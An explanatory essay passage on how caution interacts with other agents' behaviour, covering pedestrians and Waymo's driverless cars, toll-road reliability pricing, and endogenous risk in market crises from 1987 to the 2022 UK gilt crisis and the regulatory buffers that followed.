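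The result is bad for the car's passengers but not necessarily for the city. Millard-Ball thinks it might encourage neighbourhoods built around walking, although slow journeys could also discourage people from adopting driverless cars, according to a UC Santa Cruz summary. HERE's *Will autonomous cars really improve safety?* quotes him as saying that the model is "certainly not a prediction", because several outcomes are possible.

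Pedestrians can exploit driverless cars only if they can recognise them, a condition The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* takes from Millard-Ball's paper. Suppose driverless cars always stop, one human driver in ten would fail to stop, and a pedestrian gains 1 point by crossing at once but loses 1,000 if hit. A pedestrian who cannot tell the cars apart gains on average by stepping out only once about 99% of cars are driverless, whereas one who can tell them apart gains by stepping out in front of the first driverless car.

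### Waymo's record

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has since made its cars less passive. In June 2025, SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) described cars that began to roll forward before a pedestrian had fully cleared the crosswalk, as many human drivers do. Six months later, The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reported that Waymo had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". A resident had heard of one that slowed at an intersection without fully stopping. In an interview published by KRWG (2025), the Journal's reporter said that Waymo had deliberately made the cars more assertive but denied intending to make them bend the rules.

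Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, gave the reasons in a passage that Human Progress reprinted. He said that cars that are too passive become disruptive, and that more assertive driving was "really necessary" for expanding in a city as busy as San Francisco. One passenger had avoided taking Waymos downtown after sitting for several minutes behind a double-parked car. This somewhat supports the idea that a very cautious car does badly in traffic. It gives less support to Millard-Ball's mechanism, since a car can get stuck behind a double-parked car without anyone exploiting its caution.

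The cars also have a good safety record. In the company's own analysis, they have had far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance. But the cars differ from human drivers in much more than their attitude to risk. They have sensors on all sides and are never drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so caution might account for most of the difference in crashes or very little of it.

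Comparing crash rates from before and after the cars became more assertive wouldn't settle the matter either, because the software, the cities and the roads changed too. Waymo could find out by randomly assigning a more cautious version of the software to some cars and a more assertive one to the rest. The experiment would take a long time. If the cars averaged one injury crash per million miles, two groups driving 50 million miles each would have about 50 crashes each, and a result of 50 against 60 could easily be chance. The company would also have to count crashes between other vehicles, since a car that stops unexpectedly may cause a collision without being in it.

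In November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and another incident involved highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a video of a Waymo trying to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the incursions into construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred the cars from freeways on November 11. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective steps.

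Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California*). The cars run similar software, so a fault in the California cars probably affects those in Phoenix too.

The incidents may have nothing to do with assertiveness or attitude to risk. A car that doesn't recognise a closed lane will drive into it at any level of caution. Equilibrium concepts with an imagined adversary have the same limit, because they protect an agent only against events in its model of the world.

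These data show, as the driving simulation could not, that cars with a low rate of injury crashes can operate at scale in busy cities, and that their maker found excessive passivity to be a practical problem. They do not separate attitude to risk from other factors.

### Drivers who pay for a reliable trip

Human drivers' choices show their attitude to uncertainty more directly. The price of risk aversion, described earlier, assumes that drivers accept trips that are longer on average if they are more predictable. Researchers can check this assumption on toll roads, where drivers can pay for predictability.

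Terence Lam and Kenneth Small used data from 1998 to study commuters on State Route 91 in Orange County, California, who could choose between free lanes and express lanes with a toll that varied by time of day. Road sensors recorded how travel times varied from day to day. Lam and Small measured unreliability as the gap between the median travel time and the time that only one trip in ten exceeds.

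In the best model, commuters valued an hour of median travel time at $22.87. Men valued an hour's reduction in the gap at $15.12, and women valued it at $31.91. If the express lanes narrow the gap by ten minutes, that alone is worth about $2.50 to a man and $5.30 to a woman.

People pay for reliability, but they need not be risk-averse to do so. Suppose a commuter has to arrive by nine, and the trip takes 20 or 40 minutes with equal probability. The commuter has to leave at 8:20 to be sure of arriving on time. If the trip always took 30 minutes, the average travel time would be the same, but the commuter could leave at 8:30. Even someone who cares only about averages would pay for the extra ten minutes at home.

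The payments also don't show which source of uncertainty drivers dislike. Delays come from crashes, weather and roadworks as well as from the number of other cars, and the toll buys protection from all of them together. To isolate an aversion to strategic risk, a researcher would need two roads with equally variable travel times, where the variation comes from other drivers on one road and from chance on the other.

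### Risk from inside the market

In financial markets, other people's decisions cause much of the uncertainty about prices. *Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002) uses the term "endogenous risk" for shocks that arise and grow within a system rather than outside it. This risk appears when people react to their surroundings and their reactions change those surroundings.

Danielsson and Shin's first example is the Millennium Bridge in London, which opened in June 2000 and swayed so violently that it closed for more than 18 months. Each walker pushes slightly sideways with every step. If a thousand people walk independently, these pushes mostly cancel out, and the chance that everybody falls into step is practically zero. But when a gust of wind moves the bridge, everyone shifts their weight at the same moment to keep their balance, which moves the bridge further and makes them all shift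 again. Danielsson and Shin conclude that, with enough people on the bridge, walking in step becomes almost certain. In later tests, the movement grew only slightly as the number of people rose to 156, then sharply when ten more were added.

The gust is an environmental risk, and the walkers' reactions turn it into a strategic one. Danielsson and Shin argue that risk managers in finance make the engineers' mistake when they treat the market as "a game against nature". A roulette player can learn the odds by watching past spins, because the bets don't affect the wheel. Trading is closer to poker, where the odds depend on what the other players do. The difference hardly matters in calm markets with varied opinions, but prices from calm periods are little help in predicting what happens on a day when everyone wants to sell.

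The crash of October 1987 illustrates the danger. Many funds used portfolio insurance, a rule for limiting losses by selling shares as prices fall and buying them back as prices rise. Formal programmes of this kind covered about $100 billion, around 3% of the market's value. In the last three trading days before the crash, share prices fell about 10%. Under their rules, the funds should have sold around $12 billion of shares, but they had sold only $4 billion. When the market opened on Monday October 19, they still had the rest to sell.

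### Five funds and a loss limit

In an invented example, five funds hold the same share, which costs $100. Each fund must sell its whole holding if the price falls by $10 or more, and each sale lowers the price by another $4.

If bad news lowers the price by $9, nobody sells and the price stays at $91. If the news lowers it by $10, all five funds sell and the price ends at $70, so an extra $1 drop from the news lowers the final price by $21.

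The limit makes sense for each fund alone. If only one fund had it, that fund would sell, the price would settle at $86, and the fund would be safe from further losses. With five such funds, the first sells when the price is $90 and the last when it is $74. Even a fund without a limit would want to sell early if it expected the others to sell. Selling is therefore a strategic complement, like hunting hare in the stag hunt, and the fear that others will sell can be enough to make a fund sell.

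The table compares three sets of limits after outside falls of different sizes.

| Falls at which the five funds must sell | Final price after an outside fall of $9 | After $10 | After $25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all at $10 | $91 | $70 | $55 |
| $10, $20, $30, $40 and $50 | $91 | $86 | $63 |
| all at $25 | $91 | $90 | $55 |

Varied limits help by keeping the first sale from setting off the second, but only if the gaps between them are larger than the effect of a sale on the price. With limits of $10, $13, $16, $19 and $22, a fall of $10 would again set off every sale in turn and leave the price at $70. Looser limits also help, since the funds can then keep their holdings during a moderate fall. But as long as the limits are identical, a larger fall will cause the same collapse.

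The shared limit also makes extreme losses more frequent. Suppose outside news moves the price according to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $5. Without forced sales, a fall of at least $30 is a six-standard-deviation event, with a probability of about one in a billion. With the shared limit of $10, it happens whenever the news alone lowers the price by at least $10, about one time in 44. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2012) conclude more generally, in *Endogenous Extreme Events and the Dual Role of Prices*, that rules that respond to risk, together with accounting at current market prices, can make extreme outcomes common even if the underlying shocks are normally distributed.

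### August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that used computer models to trade shares suffered their worst losses ever, while the stock market hardly moved. These funds were "market-neutral", meaning that they bought some shares and bet against others of equal value so that the effects of a general rise or fall would cancel out. The press reported that some of the most consistently profitable funds lost between 5% and 30% that month.

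Khandani and Lo (2007) had no access to the funds' records for *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same type. Each day, the strategy buys shares that did worse than average the day before and bets against those that did better. They also calculated its returns at 8:1 leverage, meaning positions worth eight times the fund's own capital.

| Day | Basic strategy | With 8:1 leverage |
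|---|---|---|
| Tuesday August 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday August 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday August 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday August 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

The basic strategy's three-day loss was 7.6 standard deviations, measured by its daily variation in 2006. The chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". The losses probably looked this extreme because the standard deviations came from a period when the funds were not all selling together.

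Khandani and Lo think that one or more large funds closed their positions quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses in the mortgage market. That lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned and raised the prices of those they had bet against. The other funds lost money and cut their positions to limit the risk, which moved prices further. Khandani and Lo call the cuts "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous". With 8:1 leverage, a fund following the simulated strategy would have turned $100 on Monday evening into about $75 by Thursday evening. It would have had about $93 a day later if it kept following the strategy, but only the $75 if it sold everything on Thursday evening.

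Competition had made the funds more alike and more fragile. The simulated strategy earned 0.57% a day in 1998 but only 0.13% in 2007, so a fund in 2007 needed leverage of nearly 9:1 to match the return that 2:1 leverage had produced in 1998. The same strategy had shown no sign of distress during the crisis of August 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management suffered huge losses.

The quick recovery on Friday fits this account, since a change in the companies' real value would probably have lasted longer, but Khandani and Lo describe their hypotheses as tentative and based on indirect evidence. In a second paper with the same main title, Khandani and Lo (2011) used transactions data to refine the account. They found signs that funds reduced their positions throughout July, followed by a burst of selling on the morning of August 6. From August 8, traders who normally stand ready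 to buy and sell temporarily withdrew.

Timing can rule out some explanations without a comparison group. For example, the stock market's 3% fall on August 9 cannot have caused the losses of the previous two days. But how much smaller the losses would have been if the funds had kept their positions cannot be determined from timing.

### The gilt crisis of 2022

Gilts are British government bonds. Their prices fall when their yields, the interest rates buyers earn, rise. Many British pension schemes owned gilts through liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which buy them partly with borrowed money. The schemes did this out of caution, because long-term gilts rise and fall in value along with the pensions they owe far into the future.

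In *What caused the LDI crisis?*, Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker (2024) illustrate the weakness of LDI funds with a pension scheme that has £100. The scheme puts £30 into an LDI fund, which borrows £120 and buys gilts worth £150. If gilt prices fall by 20%, the gilts are worth only the £120 the fund owes, so its capital is gone. The scheme still has £70 elsewhere and could refill the fund, but its trustees may have to approve the transfer first. If the money doesn't arrive in time, the fund has to sell gilts.

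On September 23, 2022, the British government announced large tax cuts in its "mini-budget". Cunliffe (2022), then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, described the following days in a letter to Parliament. Yields on 30-year gilts rose by about 50 basis points (half a percentage point) on the Monday alone. The previous largest daily rise, in records going back to 2000, was 29 basis points. Fund managers warned the Bank that they might have to sell at least £50 billion of long-term gilts in a market that normally traded £12 billion a day. By Tuesday evening, several funds expected to run out of capital. Lenders would then have sold the gilts they held as security, lowering prices again in what Cunliffe called a "self-reinforcing spiral".

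Many of the schemes were not becoming poorer, because rising yields also reduce the present value of future pensions, often by more than the fall in the scheme's assets. Their funds still had to sell because the collateral a lender demands depends on the value of the gilts, not on the scheme's financial health.

On Wednesday September 28, the Bank announced that it would buy long-term gilts, and the 30-year yield fell by more than 100 basis points that day. The Bank was ready to spend £5 billion a day but bought only £3.7 billion in the first six days, which Cunliffe attributes partly to the credibility of the offer. Funds that know there is a buyer have less reason to sell before everyone else. By mid-October the total was £19.3 billion, according to mallowstreet's *Would BoE loans to pension funds have stopped the 2022 gilts spiral?*

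Gilt prices fell and LDI funds sold gilts after the mini-budget, so timing alone can't show how much of the fall the selling caused. Pinter and colleagues therefore compared gilts of similar maturity that LDI funds held in large and small amounts. The government's announcement should have affected both about equally, so any extra fall in the heavily held gilts points to forced sales. That extra fall peaked at about 7% in one version of the study and around 10% in the working paper, *Fire sales of safe assets* (2024). Both versions attribute roughly half of the total fall in prices to the selling.

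This evidence is stronger than any for August 2007, though it depends on the two groups of gilts being equally exposed to the news. If the selling also lowered the prices of gilts that the funds hardly owned, the true effect was larger. The comparison measures the effect of forced sales, not of caution, and it can't show what would have happened if the funds had held more capital or their lenders had been more patient.

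Some LDI funds served a single pension scheme, while "pooled" funds served many, which made it harder to collect new money quickly. After the researchers allowed for differences in the funds' balance sheets and managers, pooled funds sold about 11 percentage points more of their gilts than single-scheme funds did. Pensions Expert's *LDI funds sold 23bn of gilts during market turmoil* quotes Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, as saying that the pooled funds "were the forced sellers".

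### Slack and shared triggers

Two kinds of caution appear in these episodes. One adds slack, such as spare capital in a fund or a longer gap between two cars, so that an agent can absorb a shock and carry on with little effect on its neighbours. The other is a rule that requires action once losses reach a certain point. Such a rule protects an agent that acts alone, but if many agents follow it, each agent's protective action causes a shock to the next.

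Slack also gives people more time to react. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2016) compared five stock market crashes with a model that predicts how far sales of a given size move prices. In two "flash crashes", when selling was very fast, prices temporarily fell further than predicted. In 1929, prices fell less than predicted, and Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that slower selling steadied the market.

British regulators responded to the gilt crisis mainly by calling for larger buffers. The Bank of England's *Bank staff paper* (2023) sets out a recommendation that LDI funds should be able to withstand a rise in yields of at least 250 basis points. About 170 of these cover a market-wide shock of the size expected once in a century, and the other 80 cover the ordinary risks of a fund's own assets. Earlier stress tests had assumed a rise of at most 100. By Pinter and colleagues' rule of thumb, a rise of 100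 basis points lowers the price of a 20-year gilt by roughly 20%. A 20% fall would wipe out the fund in their example, which holds £150 of gilts with £30 of capital. To survive a rise of 250 basis points, that fund would need up to £75 of capital.

That money is no longer available for investments with higher returns, a cost the Bank acknowledges. In *The building blocks of resilience*, a speech for the Bank, Breeden argues that pension schemes also benefit because they avoid forced sales, which happen at temporarily low prices and remove the protection when it is most needed.

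Funds are allowed to use up the 250 basis points in a crisis, and this permission matters as much as the amount. If they had to sell as soon as their capital fell below the minimum, the minimum would become a new shared trigger for selling, like the identical limits of $25 in the example. The same problem led the British authorities to suspend a solvency test for life insurers for several weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The test required insurers to show that they could survive a further 25% fall in the market, and enforcing it could have made them all sell shares at once.

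Pinter and colleagues doubt that borrowing was the main problem, since the LDI funds' debt was at most 15% to 20% of the combined balance sheet of the funds and their pension schemes. They would rather make it easier to move money from the schemes to the funds. The Bank's recommendation partly reflects this, because it expects schemes to deliver new collateral within five days and requires a larger cushion from those that can't. Foulger explains in *Strengthening market resilience* that the Bank has also created a facility that lends to pension funds and insurers in a crisis, so that they can raise cash without selling assets.

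Similar positions have built up in the UK, where the Bank of England's *Gilt edged resilience* puts hedge funds' net borrowing against gilts at around £85 billion in June 2026. One proposal would set a minimum "haircut", the amount by which the value of the pledged gilts must exceed the loan. This would give lenders and borrowers a larger buffer from the start. According to The TRADE's *Bank of England continuing with proposals to cap hedge fund leveraging*, the worry is that a few firms with concentrated positions could unwind them at the same time. The Bank has not yet decided on any of the reforms and plans to publish an update in early 2027.
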